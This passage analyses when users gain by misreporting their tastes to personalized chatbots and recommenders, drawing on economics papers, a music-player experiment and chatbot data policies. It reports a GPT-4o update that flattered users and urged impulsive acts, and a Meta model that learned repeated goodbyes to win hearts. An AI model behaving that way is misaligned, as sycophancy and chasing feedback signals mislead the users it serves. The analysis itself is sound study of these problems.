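The developer shrinks the user's estimate toward other people's data because the user's own data are noisy, but in the example the user knew exactly what they wanted. Whether a user benefits from exaggerating depends on where the noise arises.

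Suppose first that it arises after the report. The user knows t, but the system misreads a remark, or happens to offer pairs of answers that say little about tone. The user can multiply their distance from the mean by some factor a, and so report m + a(t − m). The system receives this plus noise with variance v. The expected squared error is then

(aw − 1)²(t − m)² + w²v.

The factor a appears only in the first term, which is zero when a = 1/w. Exaggerating corrects the pull toward the mean and adds no noise. With w = 0.5 and v = 4, the user who wants an 8 has an expected squared error of 3.25 if they honestly report 8 and 1.25 if they report 10.

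Now suppose that users don't know their own tastes exactly. Each has an impression of t that is off by noise with variance v, and the system receives the report perfectly. A user who multiplies the distance between this impression and the mean by a also multiplies the mistake in it. Averaged over users, the expected squared error is

(aw − 1)²τ² + (aw)²v.

Suppose a user has a noisy impression of their own preference and multiplies its distance from the population mean by a before reporting it. The system then multiplies the reported distance by w to estimate the preference. If true preferences have variance τ² across users and the error in the user's impression has variance v, the expected squared error of the estimate is smallest when aw = τ²/(τ² + v). A well-designed system already sets w to this value, discounting the user's impression as much as the user should, so the best a is 1 and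 honesty is best on average. For example, if τ² and v are both 4, honest reports give an expected squared error of 2, and doubling the distance from the mean raises it to 4.

Both kinds of noise exist. Drawing on survey research, Dong and colleagues doubt that people's preferences are more than about 90 percent consistent on a standard reliability scale. They note that consistency drops when people have no strong attitude or when two answers barely differ. Someone with a firm, familiar taste, such as a dislike of emojis, is therefore close to the case in which exaggeration helps, while someone who vaguely feels that answers could be warmer is probably better off reporting that truthfully.

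The case for honesty also assumes that users see themselves as random draws from the population, but many people know they are not. Suppose someone has the impression that they want an 8, and they belong to a group whose tastes average 7, with the same spread as the population's. Their best guess of their true taste is halfway between, at 7.5. If the system shrinks reports halfway toward 5, honestly reporting 8 gets them 6.5, and they would have to report 10 to get 7.5. So people who know that they belong to an unusual group have a reason to exaggerate even when they are unsure of their own tastes.

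### Misreporting facts instead of tastes

Economists have studied a related problem in which users report facts about themselves and a system uses data on other people to predict what each user would like. *The Model Selection Curse* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2018) finds that a user can benefit from lying even when the system's only purpose is to predict well for that user. The paper considers a single yes-or-no characteristic, such as whether the user has visited a certain website.

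Users can have an incentive to misreport when a procedure drops characteristics whose measured effect is small. A user's answer then matters only if the characteristic is kept, which tends to happen when chance has inflated its measured effect. Honesty is still best when the noise in the data is symmetric, but skewed noise can inflate the effect so much that a user with the characteristic does better to deny it.

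Symmetric noise is no longer enough to remove the incentive to misreport when the model uses several characteristics. Eliaz and Spiegler (2022), in *On incentive-compatible estimators*, show that an estimator that drops many small effects can end up with a large bias, which a user can offset by misreporting a characteristic the estimator kept. Misreporting may be as easy as deleting cookies, but the user needs some idea of whether each characteristic raises or lowers the prediction. Users who think each effect is as likely to be positive as negative, independently of the others, have no reason to misreport.

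The 2022 paper also remarks that honesty remains optimal under ridge regression, which shrinks every effect but drops none. This is right for a single yes-or-no characteristic under symmetric noise, where the only available lie moves the prediction the wrong way. With two characteristics, however, lying can apparently be beneficial by the paper's own test. Suppose the average ideal tone is 5. Having trait A adds 3 and lacking it subtracts 3, while having trait B subtracts 1 and lacking it adds 1. A user with both traits wants 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. If the system halves both effects, the user gets 5 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 6 by answering honestly, but 5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 7, exactly what they want, by denying trait B.

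More data can reduce the incentive to misreport, though not automatically. *Non-Manipulable Machine Learning* (Caner and Eliaz, 2021) studies Lasso, a common method that shrinks effects and drops small ones, and shows that honesty becomes optimal in large samples if Lasso's penalty stays above a certain threshold. A developer who weakened the penalty to remove the incentive might lose that guarantee.

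### Exaggeration as translation

Someone who writes "extremely brief" to get moderately brief answers is misreporting in the technical sense. But if the words affect only their own instance of the model, they don't seem to be deceiving anyone. They are like a cook who sets an oven to 220 degrees to get 200 because it runs 20 degrees cold. The developer meant to give them answers they like, and the stronger wording helps with that.

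A user who writes "extremely brief" because that wording produces the length they want doesn't make anyone else's answers worse. This is harmless only if the developer doesn't also use those words as evidence for training the shared model. By contrast, a rater who gives a response a 0 instead of a 3 to lower a shared average gains at the expense of the people who wanted a 6.

Translation has drawbacks, mostly for users. They have to discover how strongly the system discounts what they report, and the discount changes. In the tone example, a user who keeps reporting 10 gets 7.5 after five data points, 8.3 after ten and 9.5 after 45. That last result is further from the 8 they want than if they had reported honestly. A new version of the model could suddenly make a carefully chosen wording stop working. People who use the scale literally get worse service early on than people who have learned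 to exaggerate. A developer could treat "extremely" as "moderately", but then people who really mean "extremely" would need a stronger word.

Translation is unnecessary if the system treats a user's setting as an instruction. Shrinkage is for inferring a taste from weak evidence, so when a user sets a dial to 8, the system can use w = 1 and deliver an 8. Users can also reach an 8 without knowing w or m by correcting the last answer, for example with "a little warmer than that", provided that the system keeps adjusting until they stop asking.

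### Tastes that the shared features cannot express

Exaggeration helps a user whose instance moves in the right direction but not far enough, but it does little for a user whose taste lies outside the shared features. Park and colleagues exclude the second case from their guarantees by assuming that some weighting of the shared features captures each user's true reward. In robotics, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) argues more generally that any finite set of features excludes some possible rewards, which limits what a robot can learn about a person's preferences.

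Suppose the only features are brevity and warmth, and a user wants answers that challenge their assumptions. No setting of the weights gives this user what they want. If challenging answers have tended to be cold, the user's choices will produce a negative weight on warmth, which makes the instance colder but no more challenging. If the user insists more strongly, it becomes colder still.

Restrictions on the weights can have a similar effect even when the right feature exists. In a simulation by Eldagla and colleagues, users disagreed about the same qualities, and the model had only one shared direction. LoRe, which doesn't allow negative weights, predicted their choices no better than chance because it could not represent a user who disliked what others liked. Either allowing negative weights or adding a second direction raised accuracy to 89 percent.

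The developer can also lose the differences between people while learning the features. Barreto and colleagues took a reward model trained without regard to who had made which comparison, and adapted its last layer to each new user. The adapted model did no better than the original.

People who least resemble the others lose the most. One of Dong and colleagues' simulated users agreed with the majority only 33 percent of the time. A model trained on that user's data alone captured their preferences, but the standard pooled model did not. The method with the best average accuracy, which combined personal and shared learning, captured them only partly. These results may understate the problem for real people. Dong and colleagues' simulated users were existing reward models, and the larger populations in *PersonalLLM* are weighted mixtures of such models, so we can learn little from tests on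 them about someone whose taste no existing reward model captures.

If none of the available features suit a user, they have little to gain by exaggerating to their own instance. A different set of features would help, and developers learn those features from many people's reports. The user therefore still has a motive to influence the shared training, perhaps by misreporting.

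## How people behave toward systems that learn their tastes

Many people misreport their tastes to music and video services, even though these services give each user a separate selection. To influence what the service recommends later, they press "like" on songs they dislike, skip videos they would enjoy and keep second accounts.

### An experiment with a music player

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people act differently when they believe a system is learning from them. They built a music player with buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart songs, and recruited 750 people online. After excluding people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually, they analysed 657. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions. The player picked songs at random whatever the participant did, so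 a systematic difference between groups could only come from what the researchers had told them.

The researchers told half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, each participant also got one of three instructions. Some were told that the algorithm would now rely more on likes and dislikes, and others that it would rely more on listening time. The rest were told only to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora.

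Participants who read that the algorithm used likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, and those who read that it used listening time rated 6.4. (The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, but these averages give about 1.8.) The group that learned nothing about the algorithm fell in between.

The promise of recommendations also led participants to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and spend less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to provide more evidence of their tastes. The effect on ratings was larger among people who used music services several times a week, who presumably care more about good recommendations.

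Cen and colleagues doubt that the results came from participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Each participant saw only one account of the study's purpose and could not easily guess what the comparison was. Some of the changes also involved behaviour that the instructions never mentioned. People who read about listening time gave fewer likes, for example, and people who expected recommendations clicked more on controls such as pause and back. The promise of recommendations also led participants under 35 to skip many more songs but had little effect on skipping among older ones, whereas a wish to please should have affected both groups similarly.

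These arguments are stronger for the promise of recommendations than for the descriptions of the algorithm. Telling people that a system relies on likes is close to asking them for likes. If participants had responded to the descriptions only to get better recommendations, those who expected recommendations should have responded more strongly. Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no good evidence that they did. Some of the response may have come from habit, or from a wish to be clear to whoever was collecting the data.

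The experiment shows that people adapt their reports to how they think a system learns. The researchers couldn't observe what anyone really thought of a song, so the extra likes may have been sincere. The evidence that some reports were false comes from what participants wrote afterwards.

### Helping the system and hiding from it

After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47 percent described doing so on the platforms they normally use, 28 percent did not, and the other answers were unclear. The 47 percent figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, and because the question suggested examples of strategic behaviour. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) got a similar result in *Recommending to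 Strategic Users*, where nearly 60 percent of respondents to an online survey about TikTok said they deliberately shape their feeds.

Some of this behaviour helps the system. One participant in the music study gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they love the band and punk in general, so the rating was accurate about the genre even though it was false about the song. Another leaves a playlist running for a day or two to get more music of that kind.

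Other people hide information about their tastes. One doesn't give a thumbs-up to some songs they like, because they don't want a feed full of similar ones. Others use private browsing for anything embarrassing or keep several YouTube accounts. Another presses "like" on things they dislike, and the reverse, so that YouTube can't pigeonhole them.

Hiding some tastes from a platform can benefit both the user and the platform. In an example from *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), a user avoids clicking on a few comedy videos that they would enjoy but that are unlike the rest of what they watch. This gives the platform a clearer picture of the user's main taste, and both do better than if the user had clicked on everything they liked.

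But a company that assumes such data shows users' true preferences can misjudge the effect of changing its algorithm. Cen and colleagues point out that users who click "like" more often under a new algorithm may be enjoying its recommendations less and trying harder to change them.

### Why minorities bear the cost

Haupt and colleagues model this behaviour on a platform whose goals match its users' exactly. A new user sees a random mix of videos and decides which to watch. The platform uses these choices to estimate the user's type, and recommends one kind of video from then on. Because the early choices also signal the user's tastes, a user may give up some entertainment at first to get better recommendations later.

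The main example has a majority, a minority and three kinds of video. With one parameter set to 0.1, the majority enjoys every video made for it, 90 percent of mainstream videos and no niche ones. The minority enjoys none of the videos made for the majority and 90 percent of both mainstream and niche videos. The platform assumes that viewing histories reflect users' true tastes.

In the outcome Haupt and colleagues describe, majority users watch exactly what they enjoy. Minority users act more stereotypically than their tastes would suggest, so that the platform won't mistake them for the majority. They watch every niche video, including the ones they dislike, and avoid mainstream videos altogether.

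The example doesn't quite support both distortions at once. In one stable outcome, the platform recommends niche videos to anyone who has watched no majority or mainstream videos. A minority user who avoids mainstream videos therefore already gets niche recommendations, and gains nothing by also watching niche videos they dislike. In another stable outcome, the platform recommends majority videos to everyone who hasn't watched a niche one. Minority users can then watch the mainstream videos they enjoy, but they benefit from watching every niche video that comes up, including those they dislike.

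In both outcomes, only minority users bear the burden. Majority users can be honest because their ordinary behaviour already gets them what they want, while minority users have to prove that they are different. Shrinkage toward the average puts a similar burden on people with unusual tastes.

Minority users who misreport their tastes can also leave each other worse off. Haupt and colleagues prove that when there are two types of user, each member of a group that distorts its behaviour would do at least as well if the other members stopped. The others' exaggeration makes the platform associate the group with extreme profiles, so a member with a more moderate history is harder to recognize as one of the group. One person's misreports can therefore affect another's feed even when the two never share one.

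Personalization creates the reason to misreport in this example. If the platform recommended mainstream videos to everyone, minority users would enjoy them as much as niche ones, and majority users would enjoy 90 percent of what they saw instead of all of it. Nobody would gain by misreporting their tastes. This requires something that nearly everyone likes, which is less plausible for a chatbot's tone than for videos.

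Haupt and colleagues suggest less drastic remedies. The platform could act as if the minority were somewhat larger than it is, promise not to use mainstream viewing for recommendations, or start new users on videos that reveal more about them. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) studies majority users who try to help minorities by misreporting their own tastes. They give high ratings to items that minorities like so that the system learns more about minority tastes.

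### From clicks to instructions

The person who loved punk but hated one punk song had no button for saying so, whereas a chatbot user can write it. Haupt and colleagues note that explicit feedback also removes the trade-off in their model, because people can say what they want without consuming anything. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) expects users to behave strategically only to a limited extent, and argues that systems in which users state their preferences and get explanations back would give them less reason to do so. The music experiment is evidence against the first claim but couldn't test the second, because participants had no way to state a preference in words.

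The music player results therefore probably don't apply well to a chatbot's settings and written instructions. They are more relevant to its memory, where a passing remark counts as a report of the user's preferences. Someone who wants a vegan recipe for a visiting friend may worry about getting vegan recipes for months and so phrase the request oddly or ask elsewhere.

Chatbot users have better tools than a like button for controlling what a system learns about them. ChatGPT offers Temporary Chats, which neither use nor update memory, so people can use them like private browsing. Users can also correct or delete a saved memory, and sometimes mark a source as irrelevant, so a one-off request for a vegan recipe needn't keep affecting later answers. But the list of sources that ChatGPT shows may omit some of what shaped an answer, so users may be unable to correct some inferences because they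 don't know about them.

What people know about the system also matters. Cen and colleagues told many of their participants what the algorithm relied on, while people who talk to a chatbot mostly have to guess. Chatbot users might therefore strategize less, or strategize just as much but less successfully.

### Steering a system that wants attention

So far we have assumed that the system tries to give users what they want. The case for honest reporting depends on this assumption, the premise of faithful choice, but a provider that earns money from users' attention may have other aims.

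Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, studies what users must do to steer an algorithm that maximizes the time they spend. In the model, users decide deliberately whether to open an item, but impulse determines how long they stay. Some users spend longer on tempting items even though they get more out of other items. If they open everything, the algorithm will keep offering the tempting items. To change what it offers, they have to refuse some items they would have mildly enjoyed, and so understate their interest in those items.

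Suppose a tempting item is worth 8 to a user and a better one is worth 10. Because of other users' habits, the algorithm offers the tempting one first, but it switches to the better one after a single refusal. A user who always accepts gets 8 each time, while one who refuses the first offer gets nothing that time and 10 each time after that. If the user gives each interaction γ times the weight of the one before, the user does better by refusing when 10γ is greater than 8.

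Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of interactions the user takes into account. With r_a for the value of the tempting item and r_b for that of the better one, refusing pays if

1/(1 − γ) > r_b/(r_b − r_a).

If the better item is worth 10 and the tempting one 8, the horizon has to exceed 10/(10 − 8) = 5 interactions. It would have to exceed 20 if the tempting item were worth 9.5, but only 1.25 if it were worth 2. Steering takes the most patience when the two items are almost equally good, which is also when the user loses least by not steering.

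A button for signalling disinterest can shorten the required horizon, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. If pressing it lowers the user's utility by 1, and the user spends twice as long on the tempting item as on the better one, the horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. The button lets users show what they want while still opening some of the tempting items.

These results are theoretical and assume that the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves. Shirali also applies the model to chatbots. A therapy chatbot that keeps validating its user might hold their attention longer but delay real progress, and the user would have to turn away from pleasant conversations to get more useful ones.

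### What users can credibly report to a provider with other aims

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed a general version of this conflict in 1982. In their model, an informed sender can report anything without penalty, and a receiver with somewhat different aims then chooses an action. With a chatbot, the sender is the user and the receiver is the provider.

Suppose users want conversations lasting from 0 to 10 minutes, with every length equally likely, and the provider wants each conversation to last one minute longer than the user does. Each side's loss is the squared difference between the conversation's actual length and the length that side wants. If the provider believed every report, it would add a minute, so users would ask for a minute less than they wanted. The provider would expect this and add two minutes, users would subtract two, and so on, until the provider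 could no longer infer from a precise report what the user wanted.

Vague reports can still be stable, and the most informative stable outcome has two messages, "short" and "long". Users who want less than 7 minutes say "short", and the provider gives them 4.5, which is their average of 3.5 plus the extra minute the provider wants. The rest say "long" and get 9.5. Someone who wants exactly 7 minutes is equally far from both lengths. Someone who wants 1 minute has no believable way to say so, and gets 4.5. If the provider wanted conversations at least 2.5 minutes longer than users did, no report would be informative.

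The provider also loses from this. Its average loss with two messages is about 3.1. If it could commit to delivering whatever length a user asked for, every conversation would be one minute shorter than it prefers, and its loss would be only 1. Users would get what they wanted and could report it honestly. When the conflict is this small, a provider can gain by giving up control, as long as users believe that it has. Convincing them is feasible for length, which anyone can check, but harder for something like the neutrality of a product recommendation.

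### Advertising and prices

Advertising has made this conflict more concrete for chatbots. OpenAI reports in *Ads in ChatGPT* that it began testing ads in the United States in February 2026, on its Free plan and its cheaper paid plan, Go. By October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. Osmundson (2026), in *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*, reports that information from a user's connected Gmail, Photos and Drive can now influence ads in Google's AI search. Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, reports that a Google DeepMind job listing points to plans for conversation-based ads in Gemini.

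ChatGPT always uses the current conversation when selecting ads. If a user has turned on both memory and personalized ads, it may also use past chats and memories. A remark that improves someone's answers can therefore also bring them ads they don't want. A person planning to move house might not mention it to avoid such ads, even though mentioning it could get them better advice. Participants in the music study described holding back searches and links in much the same way.

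OpenAI tries to keep personalized answers separate from advertising. It says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers never see conversations, and that it doesn't optimize for time spent. Users can turn off personalized ads without turning off memory, and Temporary Chats show no ads. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, also describes a prompt that asks users to opt in before their ads are personalized. Advertising is a weak reason to misreport preferences for users who use these controls and believe OpenAI's statements. Users who doubt the statements may still hold back, and they can't easily check whether ads affect answers.

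Personalized prices would give people a stronger reason to misreport their preferences. A store's shopping assistant might ask customers the most they would pay for a coat and charge 90 percent of that. A customer whose limit is $200 would then pay $180 by answering honestly, but only $108 by claiming a limit of $120.

### Competition between providers

The shopper does better if other stores also know the most the shopper will pay and want the sale. The economists Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives showed in 1988 that rival firms that can set a separate price for each customer compete those prices down toward cost. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* and find something similar for AI advice.

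Collina and colleagues compare AI providers that can treat each user differently with providers that have to offer everyone the same model. In their setup, there are several providers, and each has its own interest in what users do, like a drug company whose medical chatbot advises doctors. Each provider first commits to a way of conversing. Users then pick the provider that helps them most, talk to it and make a decision.

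The main result requires the providers' biases to differ enough. Each provider's interests must split into a separate part for each user, and some nonnegative weighted sum of the providers' parts for a user must at least approximately match that user's own interests. Personalization then gives every user roughly what they would get from a perfectly aligned model that knew only what all the providers know. A provider that withheld useful information from one user would lose that user to a rival. When everyone gets the same model, this condition isn't enough, and there can be stable outcomes in which the providers reveal nothing useful. A provider may then hold back information from everybody because it dislikes what some users would do with it.

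Collina and colleagues also checked the condition on survey data, treating demographic groups as users and existing language models as providers. The condition held approximately, and more closely as they added models, though some groups were harder to serve than others.

This weakens the case for hiding one's tastes, because a provider with rivals is less able to exploit what it knows. But providers in the model know users' preferences from the start, and users never report them, so the result can't show that honest reporting would be best. Users in the model also know which provider serves them best and can switch freely. In practice, someone whose chatbot has built up years of memories may find it hard to start again with another, so the provider that holds those memories faces less pressure from rivals.

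## Personal feedback that also trains the shared model

A provider can give every user a separate instance and still train the shared weights on what those users report. A report that changes the user's own instance then also changes everyone else's a little, so users' outcomes are no longer separate. How much users can gain by misreporting depends on how the provider uses their reports to update the weights, and on how much an exaggerated report harms the person who makes it.

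### How one person's reaction reaches everyone

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict which of its chatbot's answers would get a heart from the user. Users can press and hold on an answer to leave a heart, and about one answer in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained the model on a million examples, each with the recent conversation, the answer and whether the user had left a heart. They chose the examples so that 10 percent of the answers had hearts.

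They then trained a language model on three rewards at once. The rewards for helpfulness and safety came from annotators' judgements, and the third was the predicted chance of a heart. Finally, they released three versions to randomly chosen groups of users. The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28 percent more hearts than the version that gave them no weight.

It was also more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It had learned to say goodbye, sometimes several times in a row, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8 percent of its answers, against 0.7 percent without the heart reward. Its helpfulness score was 16 percent lower. Everyone in the group got this model, whether or not they had ever left a heart.

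Because hearts are so rare, someone who leaves them often probably has more influence than you would expect from one user among millions. Han and colleagues acknowledge that some feedback is adversarial, but they did no major filtering. Removing examples that penalized the model for proper refusals helped only marginally, so they relied on the safety reward instead. That reward may stop a campaign for dangerous answers, but it does little to stop people from exaggerating a harmless preference.

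Users can also train a shared model without rating anything. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent that suggests code as programmers type. The system records the code that a programmer finally leaves in place, and the developers train the model to suggest that code, so every correction programmers make while working serves as a report of their preferences. Programmers accepted 25.7 percent of suggestions before this training and 35.7 percent after it.

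### What opting out does

Most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default, according to Barrett (2026) in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*. ChatGPT does so on its Free, Plus and Pro plans. Users can opt out, but only for new conversations (OpenAI, *What if I want to keep my history on*). OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in.

Ratings are an exception to the opt-out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out presses thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, if users turn off the "Keep activity" setting, Google doesn't train its models on their future chats unless they submit feedback. When they submit feedback, Google also collects context that can include their last 24 hours of chats.

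Anthropic trains on chats if users allow it, and its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists thumbs feedback as a separate source of training data. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years, along with any custom styles or preferences that applied to it. An instruction someone wrote only to steer their own instance can therefore end up in the data used to train the shared model.

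When a user opts out of training, their instructions and remarks affect only their own instance, although other people's reports still change the shared weights it runs on. But a user who opts out and still rates answers chooses which conversations the developer sees. Someone who wants the shared model to be blunter could rate only the conversations in which its tact caused trouble. Each rating would be sincere, but the developer would have a one-sided sample.

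### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known case of individual reactions changing a model for everyone, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

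OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so OpenAI thinks the new signal probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger.

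User reactions also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

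Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone misreported their preferences. A user who gave a thumbs-up to a flattering answer may really have liked it without wanting ChatGPT to flatter everyone. The problem came from using reactions to single answers as evidence of how the model should treat all users, which can go wrong even when every report is honest.

Ratings may also favour agreement less than this episode suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public data sets in which people chose between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one data set, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. However, these data sets don't include ChatGPT's thumbs ratings,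 which could favour agreement more strongly.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised users more personalization among other remedies. But personalization can also increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement across 14 models by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

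### Participants who magnify their updates

No one is known to have given feedback strategically in the GPT-4o episode, but research on federated learning shows how this could happen. In federated learning, several participants, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client computes a change that would improve the model on its own data and sends it to a server, which averages the clients' changes and applies the result.

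*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) shows that differences in clients' data are enough to let them gain by magnifying their updates, even if they care only about their own accuracy and have no wish to outperform or harm the others.

In one of the paper's examples, four clients have to agree on a single number. Their ideal values are 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, and each loses the square of the distance between the common number and its ideal, except that the third client's loss counts three times. (The paper adds constants to some of the losses, which don't affect the result.) If everyone is honest, training settles on the weighted average:

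(0 + 1 + 3 × 2 + 0.5)/6 = 5/4.

Suppose the first client triples every update it sends, as though it cared three times as much as it does. The weights then sum to 8 instead of 6, and the common optimum moves to 7.5/8 = 15/16. The first client's loss falls from about 1.56 to 0.88, while the third client's rises from about 1.69 to 3.39. The other two clients' losses fall slightly because they also wanted a lower number, but the total loss rises from about 3.9 to 4.5.

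The first client could bring the optimum down further, to 0.25, by multiplying its updates by 25, and no multiple would push the optimum past the client's ideal of 0. In a related example where all clients can magnify what they send, Chakarov and colleagues find that everyone ends up with higher errors when the group is large.

The proposed remedy is a system of payments among the clients. If the others report honestly, a client can gain at most a small amount by misreporting, after payments. In experiments on image classification, tweet sentiment and Shakespeare's text, the payments removed the incentive to magnify updates.

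A group of hospitals might accept such payments, but chatbot users who give feedback for free by pressing a button probably wouldn't. Privacy protections also make it harder to charge someone who habitually exaggerates or to give their ratings less weight. Anthropic removes the link between feedback and the user's ID before using the feedback, and Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the user's account.

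The clients in Chakarov and colleagues' paper have only the shared model, whereas a chatbot user also has a personal layer. This layer reduces what the user can gain from changing the shared weights, but it also means that a single report may affect both the layer and the shared model, and the user cares about both.

### One report with two uses

Suppose a user wants a tone of 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The user's report r sets the tone of their own instance and also enters an average G of N users' reports, which sets the shared model's tone. The other users all report 5. This user wants the shared model to be at 8 too, perhaps because they care about how it treats other people, and tries to minimize

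(r − 8)² + 5(G − 8)².

The first term measures how far the user's own instance is from what they want, and the second measures the same for the shared model. The second term's weight of 5 is arbitrary and makes this user care a great deal about the shared model.

Since the others report 5, G = 5 + (r − 5)/N. Substituting this and setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives the best report:

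r = 5 + 3N(N + 5)/(N² + 5).

With ten users, this is about 9.3, and with a thousand it is 8.015, which is practically indistinguishable from an honest report. A small exaggeration always benefits the user, because moving their own instance slightly away from 8 does them almost no harm. But the harm grows with the square of the exaggeration, and in a large pool it soon outweighs the benefit of shifting the average by a tiny amount.

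Now suppose the provider separates the two uses. The user sets a personal dial to 8, and a separate rating enters only the average. That rating no longer affects the user's own instance, so it changes only the term 5(G − 8)². With ten users, the rating would have to be 35 to bring the average up to 8, so the user does best by reporting the maximum, 10. The same is true in any larger pool.

| Users in the average | Best report if it also sets the user's own instance | Gain over honesty | Best report if it affects only the average | Gain over honesty |
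|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.29 | 1.7 | 10 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 8.15 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 8.015 | 0.0002 | 10 | 0.06 |

Separating the channels therefore gives users exactly the instance they want, but it also means that exaggerating in the shared channel no longer distorts that instance. The gain from exaggerating also shrinks more slowly as the number of users grows. Ten times as many users make it only about ten times smaller when the uses are separate, compared with about a hundred times smaller when one report has both uses.

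The gain from misreporting is still negligible in a pool of millions of users, but an average that weights everyone equally may understate one person's influence. *LLM Hypnosis* finds that a single user's ratings can alter a model for everyone.

The thumbs buttons on today's chatbots seem closer to the separate rating. Anthropic doesn't combine a user's feedback with their other conversations, so a thumbs-down probably does little to change that user's own Claude. Users can't give a 10 with these buttons, but they can still exaggerate by giving a thumbs-down to an answer they found only slightly too long, or by rating every answer that supports their view. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was building real-time feedback that would directly influence a user's own chats. If the same feedback also trained the shared model, users would again have some reason not to exaggerate, because doing so could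 make their own chats worse.

People who exaggerate in their instructions or ordinary use already have to live with the results. Someone who writes "always be extremely warm" to influence future training has to put up with an extremely warm chatbot in the meantime. Tencent's programmers would have to leave bad code in their own projects, at least until the system had recorded it. This evidence is harder to fake than a rating, although people with enough at stake could open a second account and exaggerate there. The evidence can also mislead a developer when users exaggerate only to offset shrinkage.

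### Sorting tastes from errors

A provider could avoid many of these problems by not training the shared model on users' tastes. It would use a complaint about tone to adjust only that user's instance, and a complaint about a wrong date to help correct the model for everyone. Users would gain nothing by exaggerating their tastes, because those would never affect the shared weights.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, sorted feedback in this way to prepare data for an experiment. They used one language model to find places in real conversations where users had criticized or questioned an answer, and a second to judge whether each piece of feedback should apply to all future users with the same question. Feedback counted as general if it identified a factual error, a logical flaw, a safety problem or missing crucial information,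 and as subjective if it concerned the user's own circumstances or matters such as tone or length. For example, someone might ask for a pasta recipe and only afterwards say it should be vegan.

The model classed 47.9 percent of the feedback as general. A human annotator checked 165 of its classifications and found 86.1 percent correct and 7.3 percent wrong, but didn't know enough about the subject to judge the rest. This accuracy suggests that sorting feedback is practical when people aren't trying to influence how it is sorted.

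If people knew about the sorting, some could gain by presenting their tastes as errors. The model's only inputs are the conversation and the feedback. Suppose one user writes "make it shorter" and another complains that the answer buried the crucial step under irrelevant detail. Both may want the same thing, but only the second complaint would count as a defect and reach the shared model. This is an inference from how the sorting works. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't test it, and the people in their data presumably didn't know their feedback would be sorted.

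A user who cares only about their own instance would have little reason to mislabel a complaint, since the honest label already sends it where it helps. The users who are tempted are those with external preferences and those who want something their personal layer can't provide, such as better reasoning about medicine. For them, the honest label allows only personal changes, while the false one allows changes to the shared model. The fixed-menu premise therefore fails, much as it did for the serious person who claimed to be playful to get a warmer tone.

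Many users would do the same thing without being dishonest. Someone who likes careful caveats may believe that an answer without them lacks crucial information, while someone who likes direct answers may consider the caveats a flaw. Both would report an error, and the provider would have to decide which of them was right, so sorting wouldn't have removed the original disagreement.

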